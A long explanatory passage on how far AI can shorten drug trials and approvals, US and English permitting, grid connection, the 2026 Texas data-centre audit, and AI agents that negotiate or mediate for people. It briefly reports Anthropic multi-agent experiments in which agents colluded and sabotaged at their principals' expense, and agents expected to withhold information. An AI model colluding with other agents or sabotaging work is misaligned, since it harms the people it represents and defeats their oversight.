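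Amodei suggests that regulators should have approved even these vaccines sooner, in about two months. But Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half the participants to have two months of safety follow-up after the second. The dosing gap and follow-up alone take nearly 12 weeks. By 9 November, Pfizer had strong evidence that its vaccine worked, but still had to wait for enough safety data before applying to the FDA.

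A two-month timeline would therefore have required regulators to accept less safety data and probably to skip the smaller trials. That might have been the right choice when thousands of people were dying every day, but it would have added risk that better analysis alone could not have avoided. In December 2020, regulators granted only emergency authorisation. The FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine in August 2021.

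### The RECOVERY trial

Britain's RECOVERY trial tested treatments on patients in hospital with Covid-19. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after the researchers drafted the protocol. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial compared 2,104 patients who received the drug with 4,321 who received usual care.

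The trial ran through the National Health Service, so 176 hospitals could follow one simple protocol. Staff filled in short online forms, and the researchers used national records to learn who had died. The regulator and ethics committee gave the trial priority, and Britain's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients. Staff still needed consent for each patient, but the form was short. If a patient was too ill to decide, a relative or a doctor independent of the trial could consent instead.

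RECOVERY collected less detail than a company would normally need to license a new drug, and doctors and patients knew who was receiving dexamethasone. This did little harm to the main result, because it is hard to misjudge whether someone has died. It also helped that the researchers measured deaths within 28 days and that doctors already knew dexamethasone's side effects from decades of use. A trial of a new drug for a slow disease could copy the simple forms and shared records, but it would still need longer follow-up.

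### Australia's notification scheme

Australia lets most early-stage trials begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the national regulator. The regulator can inspect or stop a trial but does not repeat the committee's scientific review. Teslo reports in Asimov Press that Australian sites can start dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones. She would like the United States to adopt the Australian approach for most first trials of conventional drugs.

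That figure is rough because it comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. The FDA's formal wait is 30 days, which could explain a twofold difference only if the whole American process took about 60 days. Most of the gain probably comes from other differences, such as a smaller application that takes less time to prepare.

The scheme depends on ethics committees that include, or can consult, people who can judge toxicology and trial design. If American committees lacked that expertise, removing the FDA's review would remove a safety check. Teslo therefore proposes accredited committees with more scientific expertise, and would still let the FDA intervene in high-risk cases such as novel gene therapies. Notification would not shorten Phase III trials, which take up most of the time.

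### The FDA's priority vouchers

In June 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced a programme promising decisions on selected drugs within one or two months. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, reviewers discuss each application with senior officials from across the agency, and the standards for safety and effectiveness have not changed. To qualify, a drug must serve a national priority, such as meeting a large medical need, lowering prices or moving manufacturing to the United States.

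Part of the speed comes from starting earlier. TechTarget reports that companies had to submit manufacturing data and a draft label at least 60 days before the final application, so a two-month review means about four months from the first documents to the decision. That is roughly three times faster than a standard 12-month review, whereas counting only the two-month review would make it six times faster.

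By November 2026, 22 drugs had received vouchers and 12 of them had won approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. Wingrove and Abutaleb report in *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat* that the programme saved eight months or more for several drugs. Saving eight months in the 34-month timetable above would make the whole path about 1.3 times faster, a bigger gain than from AI-assisted recruitment.

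The speed put pressure on the reviewers. According to the Associated Press report carried by The Independent, some staff working on an obesity pill were told they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline, and officials were unsure who had the legal authority to sign approvals. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, said the FDA could not review an application in the usual detail in one or two months. The agency did delay two drugs in the programme, partly over safety concerns. The approvals are too few and too recent to show whether the faster reviews missed problems.

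The consumer group CSPI (2026) also objected to how the FDA chose the drugs, arguing that some of the national priorities fell outside the agency's remit and made the selection political. The White House had announced vouchers alongside price cuts by drug companies. BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’* reports that an internal memo confirmed that a senior official had interfered in the review of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, and that Sanofi had reportedly asked to give up its voucher.

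The programme also depended heavily on its founder, Makary. Congress had authorised the FDA's older fast-track schemes, but the rules for the vouchers existed mostly on the agency's website. Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has issued no new vouchers since. Six people told Wingrove and Abutaleb that the agency had shelved the programme, although a government spokesperson said it was continuing. Psychiatric Times reports that the remaining drugs may return to standard reviews. One is a depression treatment based on psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms. Even after FDA approval, its maker could not sell it until the Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states had changed the drug's legal classification.

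## Permits, public consultation and local consent for building

A power line needs permission from landowners and public authorities along its entire route, and each may have a different reason to refuse. By contrast, a company can usually sell a medicine nationwide once the national drug regulator approves it.

### What a power plant needs before it can run

Suppose a company wants to build a large power plant partly on federal land in the United States. It has to buy or lease the private land and get a permit for the federal part. If the plant could significantly affect the environment, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires the federal agency in charge to complete an environmental impact statement before it decides on the permit. The agency announces the study, publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and other agencies, and answers them in a final version.

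The company also applies to connect the plant to the grid. The grid operator works out which new lines and equipment the connection would need and how much the company should pay for them. State and county governments may require their own permits, and opponents can challenge many of these decisions in court.

The environmental figures below come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which covers 1,903 statements. The time to a grid agreement comes from a July 2026 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, as reported by the American Public Power Association. The time to operation comes from Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

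| Step | Median time | Projects covered |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to final environmental statement | 2.2 years | Statements finished in 2024 |
| Final statement to the agency's decision | 2.8 months | 2010 to 2024 |
| Grid request to signed connection agreement | Well over 3 years | 2025 |
| Grid request to commercial operation | 4.8 years | Plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 |

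If the company starts the environmental review and the grid application on the same day, the agency will typically decide after about 29 months, while the grid agreement will take more than 36. The grid application then finishes last, so an AI system that wrote the environmental statement instantly would save no time. These figures are medians for different groups of projects, so the order could easily be reversed for a particular plant. For a transmission line, the environmental review is more likely to finish last.

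The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, says about 99% of federal environmental analyses take a shorter form than a full environmental impact statement. The middle option, an environmental assessment, took an average of 9.6 months at the Department of Transportation. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. But the 1% of analyses that require a full statement include many of the largest projects, and 15 of the 1,903 statements took between 13 and 14 years.

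For England's largest energy and transport projects, the law gives examiners six months to examine an application and three more to make a recommendation, and a minister then has three months to decide. That adds up to a year, less than half the American median for the environmental statement alone. However, an English developer does most of its environmental studies and consultation before that year begins, and ministers can extend their deadline, so the whole process takes considerably longer.

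### Drafting, queues, fixed periods and disputes

A project's wait for permission has at least four parts: drafting and analysis, queues for busy staff, periods fixed by law, and disputes. The official figures do not separate them. The Council on Environmental Quality could not exclude the months when work on an environmental impact statement had stopped, because agencies had not consistently recorded them.

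How much AI can shorten a permit review depends on how long each part of the review takes. In an invented example, a 26-month review consists of 8 months of drafting, 10 months of waiting for staff, 2 months of legally required comment periods and 6 months of disputes over the site. If AI makes the drafting ten times faster, the review takes about 19 months, a 1.4-fold speed-up. If AI also frees enough staff time to halve the waiting, the review takes about 14 months, a 1.9-fold speed-up. Even with instant drafting and no waiting for staff, the comment periods and disputes would still take 8 months.

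Federal rules made agencies wait at least 30 days between the final environmental impact statement and their decision, which accounts for only about a third of the median gap of 2.8 months. The Council on Environmental Quality concluded that something other than its own rules was delaying these decisions, but its figures do not show whether the cause was busy staff, missing funds or political disagreement.

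The median time to complete a US environmental impact statement fell from 43 months for those finished in 2019 to 26 months for those finished in 2024, which is about 1.7 times as fast. AI could not have helped much, because most of the later reviews began before capable AI writing tools were available. The Council on Environmental Quality credits changes in law and policy and extra investment in permitting, but says more analysis is needed to establish the effect of each.

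Connecting new power plants to the grid has mostly become slower. PV Tech's *US grid connection backlog, dominated by solar, grows to 2.6TW in 2023* reports that the typical time from request to operation rose from less than two years for plants built in 2000–2007 to more than four years for those built in 2018–2023. The latest median is 4.8 years, down from the previous 5.5. Grid operators had far better computers in 2023 than in 2000, so faster calculation evidently did not prevent the increase.

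### Why many veto holders slow a project

If a project needs ten consents and each has an independent 90% chance of being granted, it has about a 35% chance of getting all ten. The chance is usually higher in practice because the decisions often depend on the same things, such as how popular the project is.

How long a refusal delays a project depends on whether the other nine consents still hold. If the developer has to change the plan and ask all ten parties again after any refusal, with the same odds each time, getting every consent takes an average of 2.9 rounds, or 17 months at six months a round. If everyone who has agreed stays bound and only those who refused decide again, the average falls to 1.8 rounds, or 11 months.

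AI could shorten the process, even if nobody answered faster, by helping the developer predict objections and design around them. If this raised each party's chance of agreeing from 90% to 95%, all ten would agree 60% of the time. Even if every refusal restarted the process, the developer would need only 1.7 rounds on average, or 10 months. This works only for objections that a better design can meet. Someone who doesn't want a power line anywhere near her home will probably refuse the improved version too.

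Some owners refuse because waiting may get them more money, a problem economists call holdout. For example, a power line might earn its developer $20 million beyond the cost of building it, and need land from 100 owners who would each lose $50,000. The owners' losses total $5 million, so the developer could compensate everyone and still profit. But once the developer has paid 99 of them, the last owner can demand almost the full $20 million, because the line is worthless without her land. If many owners see this coming, each has a reason to wait until the others have signed.

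Governments can prevent holdout by letting a developer buy land compulsorily at a price set by a court. This speeds up the project by removing the owner's right to refuse, but an owner who is attached to her farm may feel that she has lost more than the market price she receives. Developers can also sign contracts that take effect only if enough owners agree, so they have less money at risk when they reach the last owner.

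Agreements can also delay each other. A power plant needs a site, a grid connection, equipment, a lender and a buyer for its electricity. The lender may want to see the grid agreement before it commits money, while the grid operator may want a deposit before it studies the connection. If one agreement fails, the others may have to change.

When a developer withdraws a proposed power plant from the queue for a grid connection, the grid operator may have to recalculate which upgrades the remaining plants need. Their share of the cost can then rise, which may lead more developers to withdraw. According to the American Public Power Association, 75% of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 had been withdrawn by the end of 2025, and only 13% had come online. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing a connection agreement. AI could repeat the calculations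 quickly, but each remaining developer would still have to decide whether to pay its new share of the cost.

### Dourado's argument about the largest sectors

The economist Eli Dourado argues that law and local politics, more than technology, hold back the largest sectors of the economy, such as housing and energy. If he is right, AI could transform software and office work but do surprisingly little for the economy as a whole, because people spend much of their money in sectors that face these limits.

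Suppose a town permits 100 new homes a year and builders want to build 300. If AI reduces the work and cost of designing and building each home, productivity rises, but builders still put up only 100. Buyers gain little because homes are as scarce as before, and much of the saving probably goes to the owners of land with permission to build.

Some evidence suggests that permission is a serious limit. In *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), a post from England's housing ministry (MHCLG), the president of the Royal Institute of British Architects cites research in which 80% of architects' practices reported significant delays from planning backlogs and more than 10% had abandoned projects. The grid figures are weaker evidence, because developers also withdraw when they can't find finance or a customer, and some never seriously intended to build.

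AI could also make some consents easier to get by improving the technology, so technology and consent are less separate than Dourado's argument suggests. A data centre that recycles its cooling water gives its neighbours less to object to. A cheaper way of putting cables underground could win over people who object to pylons. If a project becomes far more profitable, the developer can offer residents more.

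If AI makes the benefits of building much larger, voters and companies will have a stronger reason to demand looser rules. But the people who live next to a site bear most of the noise and disruption, while the benefits often go to people elsewhere. Much of the disagreement about Dourado's argument is over whether pressure from those who would benefit can overcome local resistance.

### AI in planning offices and grid companies

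English councils have tested some of the best-documented tools. PlanAI, which Greater Cambridge's planning service developed with the University of Liverpool, summarises public consultation comments. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that PlanAI cut analysis time in a first trial from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Five more authorities then reported efficiency gains of around 90%.

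Those savings are in task time, but some of the five authorities also needed two to three weeks to remove personal details, format the data and rerun the tool until the results were usable. For a consultation as small as the one in the first trial, this preparation would take longer than reading the comments by hand. The tool is more useful in a place like Greenwich, which received 3,000 comments and had three months to process them and prepare a revised plan. Even there, some of the tool's links between comments and policies were wrong, and officers had to check them.

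Greater Cambridge also let people opt out of AI summaries, and about 5% did in its latest consultation. If officers had read 5% of the first trial's comments by hand, it would have taken them about 55 minutes. The whole analysis would then have taken 70 minutes instead of 16, cutting the speed-up from 69 times to about 16. This is another example of Amdahl's law, but the council considered the extra time worthwhile to avoid discouraging people from taking part.

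PlanAssist, which Google DeepMind developed with the British government, handles routine planning applications, such as those for loft conversions and extensions. It checks that the documents are complete, compares the plans with local and national policy, looks for neighbours' objections and drafts a report. A planning officer, who can edit the report, makes the decision. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports a reduction in assessment time of up to 58%. OKdiario's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo y más del 70 %* adds that, according to the company, officers in the three test councils approved more than 70% of the reports unchanged.

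No one has yet shown that AI gets residents their planning decisions sooner. The government wants to halve the average time for household applications from eight weeks to four, but officers spend little of those eight weeks working on any one application. *A year of transforming England’s planning system* (MHCLG, 2025) reports that ordinary planning software, without AI, cut the time needed to check and assess a household application by 40%, or 35 minutes in Lambeth. This implies that the work took about an hour and a half before the software was introduced. Doing it instantly would barely shorten an eight-week wait directly, though it would let officers get to other applications sooner.

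Household applications make up nearly 70% of the roughly 350,000 planning applications English councils receive each year, so assessing them faster might shorten the queue considerably. But the law gives neighbours at least 21 days to comment, which leaves only one week for everything else if a council is to decide within four weeks. Even if the ministry achieved its long-term goal of near-instant processing, decisions would still take at least three weeks unless Parliament shortened or removed the comment period.

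The trial is expanding to 15 councils for 12 months, which should provide better evidence. But since 31 October 2026, a new rule has allowed officers to decide simple cases without waiting for a committee of councillors, so waiting times could fall even if PlanAssist has no effect. Researchers could isolate PlanAssist's effect by comparing the 15 councils with similar ones that follow the new rule but don't have the tool.

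A third tool, Extract, turns old paper plans into digital data. New Start's *AI tool ‘Extract’ to speed up planning applications* reports that in trials Extract cut the time per document from between one and two hours to three minutes. The digital data could help with every later application in the same area, but the trial figure is again for task time.

Many US grid operators are adopting AI and automation for their connection studies, according to the American Public Power Association. Berkeley Lab has not yet worked out how much these tools and other recent reforms have contributed to the shorter waits. It is too early to credit the tools, because operators have changed several things at once, including their rules for applicants.

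### AI makes objecting cheaper too

Residents can use AI to write objections as easily as developers can use it to write applications. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that one AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. At five minutes each, an officer would need more than three working weeks to read them. Councils also told Peters that they were receiving more complaints and requests for information and could not afford more staff to answer them.

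Longer objections take more work to handle. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a Midlands resident who sent more than 500 apparently AI-written emails about one housing scheme, including an error-filled 160-page report on the developer's 35-page transport statement. This account comes from a land promoter, who has an interest in fewer objections, but planning lawyers have noticed the same trend. Haycock's *AI In Planning Casework* (2026) describes a growing number of very long submissions with factual mistakes, including on nationally significant projects.

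AI can also add objections that residents did not have. Longwall found a case in which a resident accidentally sent the council an entire conversation with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had drafted a letter about the resident's own concerns, and when the resident asked what else to add, it suggested flooding, heritage and community identity. Some of these points may have been valid, but the council could learn less from them about what local people cared about than from the resident's own concerns.

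In principle, planning officers judge an objection on its merits, however many people make it. They still have to read every letter to find out whether it contains anything new, and *Are we consulting with people*, from the planners' professional body, the RTPI, notes that the law requires them to consider each one. Councils can use AI to group similar letters, but an officer who relies on the summary may miss a point that only one letter raises, such as an unmapped drain.

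Officers may also have to check whether objectors exist. Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist* reports that a property company's chief executive pleaded guilty to using AI to create fake objections to a London nightclub. Checking identities would deter this kind of fraud but make it slightly harder for everyone else to take part.

AI also lets residents who work long hours or write English poorly cite the relevant policy in their objections without paying a consultant. Some of the extra work for councils therefore comes from people who always had a right to be heard but could not easily use it.

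The Planning Inspectorate, which handles appeals and large projects in England, has responded by making people responsible for what they submit. Rules it updated in September 2026 require them to say how they used AI and what checks they made. Authorities that use AI to summarise comments must still provide the originals. Longwall suggests going further, with word limits, firm deadlines and polls of a representative sample of residents. A poll could show the whole community's views more accurately than letters from whoever chooses to write, but it would probably miss a problem that only one neighbour knows about.

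### Deadlines, exemptions and fewer lawsuits

In 2023, Congress introduced a two-year deadline for environmental impact statements, which agencies can extend. Agencies finished 41% of statements within two years in 2024, up from 24% in 2019, but most of the 2024 reviews had begun before the deadline existed. A deadline works best when a review is delayed because it has low priority, since officials can do it sooner. If they are already busy, they will need more staff, less thorough reviews or longer waits for their other work.

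A target for approval times may achieve little if there is no penalty for missing it. The US Army Corps of Engineers aims to approve mitigation banks within 225 days of federal processing. These banks are restored habitats whose owners sell environmental credits to developers. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *The Time it Takes for Restoration* (2026) finds that approval times have stayed broadly steady. The median fell by 12 days, but the average remains well above the target.

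Hurried reviews may also lead to more disputes later. The R Street Institute (2021) found that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face lawsuits. Speed may not be the cause, because logging and other forest projects may attract more opposition anyway. Still, a shorter review might save less time than it appears to.

Exempting a project from review saves more time than speeding up the review. Exemptions suit projects whose effects officials already understand, such as replacing equipment at an existing site. But a broad exemption may also cover an unusual project that damages a wetland or a water supply, and no one may check until after construction. AI might help by comparing each exempted project with maps and past cases and flagging the unusual ones, so that officials could spend their time on the few that need careful review.

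Courts can also shorten the permit process. In 2025, in a case about a railway in Utah, the US Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies when deciding whether an environmental review was good enough. Developers now face less risk of having to redo a review, and agencies have less reason to write hundreds of extra pages to guard against lawsuits. However, residents lose some of their power to make an agency correct its mistakes.

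Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can create months of uncertainty. A committee was first inclined to refuse a student housing block in Manchester in November 2023, and the block was not approved until June 2024. Local Government Lawyer's *Protesters fail in JR bid over incorrect planning guidance* reports that the judge rejected both of the residents' arguments in the court case that followed. Preparing the documents faster would not have removed the disagreement.

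In 2025, the US Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations and told agencies to adopt their own procedures, according to the National Law Review. An agency can now simplify its process without waiting for a common rule. Differences between agencies' procedures may be harder to manage on projects that involve several of them, although the council's guidance includes a template that could limit those differences.

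### The Texas pause on data centres

AI companies face these limits themselves, because they need large data centres and the electricity to run them. By the summer of 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had requests for 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times the state's record demand of 91 gigawatts. Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, reports that data centres accounted for roughly 90% of the requested capacity.

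ERCOT had been preparing to study large connection requests together in a group called Batch Zero. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most applicants had until 24 July to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, which is $25 million for a 500-megawatt site. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and told regulators to approve no more connections until the audit was complete. ERCOT halted the Batch Zero study.

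Through the audit, Texas Governor Abbott wanted to find out how much power and water each data center project would use, who owned it, what tax breaks it received and how it would deal with noise and traffic. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) warned lenders that no one knew how long the audit would take and advised them to plan for open-ended delays. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, adds that the pause could affect ERCOT's forecast of electricity demand.

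In September, Abbott also asked the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the regulator said ERCOT had completed the audit. But KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), published on 3 December, shows ERCOT was still working on it. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings a week later, four and a half months after Abbott's order.

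AI could shorten only part of that time. The survey had more than 250 questions and covered more than 400 projects. Software could sort through the 100,000 or more possible answers in hours. The companies still had to supply the information, and by December they had done so for 95% of projects. Companies had said they were open to letting ERCOT publish their individual answers for only six projects. Officials then have to decide how much water use or strain on the grid is acceptable, and they can't do that from the data alone.

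Pausing for a few months for the audit could also shorten some later waits for serious projects. Many requests are speculative, and some developers have applied for the same project in several places. The chair of the state's utility commission said in June that much of the requested load would never arrive. Removing speculative and duplicate requests would let ERCOT plan for a more realistic number of sites.

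Some data centres went ahead despite the August pause. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that the pause did not cover sites under construction with grid approval, sites that generate their own power, or parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. Construction of one site in Abilene, built for OpenAI's Stargate programme, began in June 2024. By 10 September 2026, the cloud company Oracle had received six of the site's eight buildings, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. The research group Epoch AI puts the capacity of those six at 618 megawatts. Building and delivering them took 27 months, less than half the median wait for a new power plant to connect and start operating.

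The comparison is rough because a data centre uses power and a plant supplies it, and the 27 months exclude planning before construction. Still, Abilene shows how quickly a company can build when it has land, power and a city that wants the project. In the debate described in the first section, Cotra expected AI companies to change drastically before the rest of the economy. Sites like Abilene make that more plausible, because the companies need only a few places to consent.

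A data centre that avoids the grid by running its own gas turbines still needs an air permit, and its neighbours have to live with the noise and fumes. Abilene also shows how unevenly the effects fall. Oracle representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year for the city, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the site at about 100. Kern reports that rents in the city have risen by nearly 50%, which benefits landlords at tenants' expense.

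Opposition has begun to affect elections and local decisions. Loudoun County in Virginia, one of the world's largest data-centre hubs, voted to pause new applications around the time DCD published *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers wrote stricter rules. She takes office on 19 January 2027, so developers who wait for the audit to end may then face a second pause.

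## AI agents that negotiate, mediate or decide for people

Officials, landowners and patients can each deal with only a few people at a time, and often take days to reply. An AI agent acting for one of them could reply in seconds and negotiate with thousands of others at once. If both sides used agents, most of the waiting between messages would disappear.

Suppose a company wants to lease a warehouse roof for solar panels. It spends two weeks tracing the owner, three learning what the owner wants, one drafting terms and six exchanging offers. The owner's board then takes four weeks to approve the lease, so the whole process takes 16 weeks. Agents might trace the owner, draft the terms and bargain in about a day, and learn what the owner wants in one week instead of three. If the board still took four weeks, the lease would take just over five weeks, about three times faster. If the board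 had authorised its agent in advance to accept certain terms, the lease would take just over a week, about 14 times faster.

| Part of an agreement | What an agent can shorten | What still needs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the other party | Searching records and contacting many candidates at once | Deciding whether to deal with strangers |
| Learning what each side wants | Asking questions at any hour and inferring tastes from past choices | Working out what she wants and correcting wrong guesses |
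| Proposing terms | Drafting and comparing many versions | Ruling out what she could never accept |
| Bargaining | Exchanging offers in seconds | Setting limits and reconsidering them |
| Giving binding assent | Accepting terms within limits she has set | Granting that authority, or agreeing herself |
| Enforcing the agreement | Checking deliveries and payments, preparing claims | Deciding whether to sue, and a judge's ruling |

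### Cheaper bargaining and the Coasean argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using markets is expensive. Buyers and sellers have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. In 1960 he added that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people would bargain their way to the most valuable arrangement, whoever held the rights at the start.

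For example, a workshop's night shift might earn its owner $500 a week and cost the neighbours $300 in lost sleep. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the owner can pay them between $300 and $500 a week to accept the noise, and both sides gain. The deal creates $200 of value a week, so it would be worth making if negotiating and monitoring it cost $5 a week, but not if they cost $250.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. Transaction costs are often the cost of human labour, and agents could do much of that labour very cheaply. A person wants to finish a negotiation because her time is scarce, but an agent can keep many negotiations going for months. In one of their examples, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

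Agents could also make better matching methods practical. Deferred acceptance, which economists have known since 1962, can match workers to jobs so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. Each side must rank its options, which is too much work when there are thousands. An agent could draft the ranking from an ordinary-language description of what its user wants. It could also ask an employer about maternity leave without revealing which applicant wants to know.

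Not everyone wants to hand these tasks to an AI agent. In slides for the same work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) mention Kurt Vonnegut's essay about the pleasure of going out to buy an envelope. Some people may likewise want to meet the neighbour whose land they are buying.

### Congestion and strategic behaviour

Shahidi and colleagues do not claim that easier bargaining will necessarily make markets work better. When agents make applying for jobs almost effortless, each applicant has a reason to send more applications. If everyone applies for ten times as many jobs, employers receive ten times as many applications for the same number of vacancies and may find it harder to pick the right person. Planning offices face a similar problem with AI-written objections. Platforms could charge a small fee for each application or limit the number, but this would bring back some of the difficulty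 that agents had removed.

Sellers may also respond by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to bring prices for the same product closer together, but this largely did not happen. A shopping platform's agent may favour the platform's own products, and the platform may restrict access for agents that buyers bring.

Even if bargaining took no time or effort, some good deals would still fail because each side gains by hiding the price it would accept. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either valuation could be higher, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. In a standard example, each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Under the best possible procedure, the two trade only if the buyer values the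 item at least $25 more than the seller does. This completes 56% of the worthwhile trades, but those produce 84% of the possible gains because the failed trades are the least valuable.

Faster negotiators do not change this result, because the failures come from private information. Agents could do better if they could prove what their users would accept. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides could commit their agents in advance to rules about what to ask and disclose. But a seller could still give her agent an inflated minimum price, and Shahidi and colleagues expect some buyers' agents to withhold information to get a better deal.

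### Agents that bargained for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded their users' belongings. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person received a $100 budget. Claude-based agents then posted offers and haggled in ordinary language for a week, without asking their users to approve anything.

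The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards. The deals' average rating was about 4, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. The experiment shows that people can give up approving each deal and still be fairly satisfied, at least when deals average about $20 and the other party is a colleague. Anthropic says it does not think real agents should work without any human approval.

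Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals did not count. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, then its strongest. Users with Opus completed about two more deals than users with Haiku. Across all four versions, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

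People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger agent rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one, a split that chance could easily produce. If people can't tell that an agent is losing them money, they are unlikely to replace it or limit its authority. Regular checks by someone else could help but would take human time.

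In Anthropic's market, sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively received about $6 more per item, mostly because they had named higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for the prices people had asked for, the instructions made no significant difference. *Agentic Interactions*, a 2025 study by Alex Imas and colleagues, seems to point the other way. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), it found that results still varied substantially between the people who delegated. The two findings may be compatible, because the limits people set may matter more than the style they request.

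One participant's agent guessed his taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, because it did not know he had it. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested more carefully for such gaps in what an agent knows about the person it represents. Employees in six offices each gave away a book, talked to Claude for about five minutes and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare the agent's ranking with theirs.

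The agent put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as its user, or about 27 of the 45 pairs that ten books form. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would get 50%. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about people, and less because they traded badly. A longer interview would probably help, but it would take more of the person's time, which the agent was supposed to save.

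Shahidi and colleagues write that an agent may misunderstand its user because she can't state everything she wants, or because it misreads what she does state. They expect people to delegate sooner when preferences are simple. A house seller mostly cares about the price and how soon the house sells, whereas a buyer also cares about the commute, the schools, the light and dozens of other things. Community consent to a new power line is probably more like the buyer's decision, since residents may care about the view, noise, wildlife and whether the company treats them fairly. An agent also has to recognise when a new offer raises a question its user has never considered, and ask her.

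### Negotiations between companies

Companies can often describe their aims more precisely than individuals can, for example as the lowest total cost, a delivery date and an acceptable risk of failure. A large manufacturer may have thousands of small suppliers and no staff to negotiate with each one, so it offers them all standard terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* notes that AI agents could bargain with every supplier, but that a systematic mistake would then recur in every contract. The study therefore compares the agents' results with what economic theory predicts for well-informed, rational bargainers, not with how people bargain.

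An earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), found that agents based on the older model GPT-4o could gain as much from trading as people did, though purpose-built statistical programs gained more than either. According to the study, similar gains can hide different behaviour. An agent that concedes too readily invites the other side to exploit it, while one that pushes too hard may damage a relationship the company needs for years.

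AI agents may have more difficulty with projects that need many organisations to agree than with two-sided trades. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They have more trouble when each has its own goals and none is in charge, as in most negotiations between a developer, a grid operator, a lender and a council. Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents also produced collusion and sabotage. Colluding agents might reach agreement very quickly, at the expense of the people they represent.

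*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company processed more contracts and closed more sales per salesperson. But reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week, so staff built tools to monitor the agents. An executive who relies on such tools when she signs contracts will accept some that she would have refused if she had read them herself.

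### The Habermas Machine

In many disputes, the parties first have to find out what they have in common. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator for this purpose. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion.

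Tessler and colleagues trained an AI system to write statements that groups would approve of. Their experiments involved 5,734 participants in Britain. In small groups, people each wrote their opinion on a political or social question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and selected one with broad support. Members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

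Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's about 56% of the time, and rated the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points on average, as if four people in 100 had changed sides on an evenly split question. Tessler and colleagues found no such change when people only read each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have helped.

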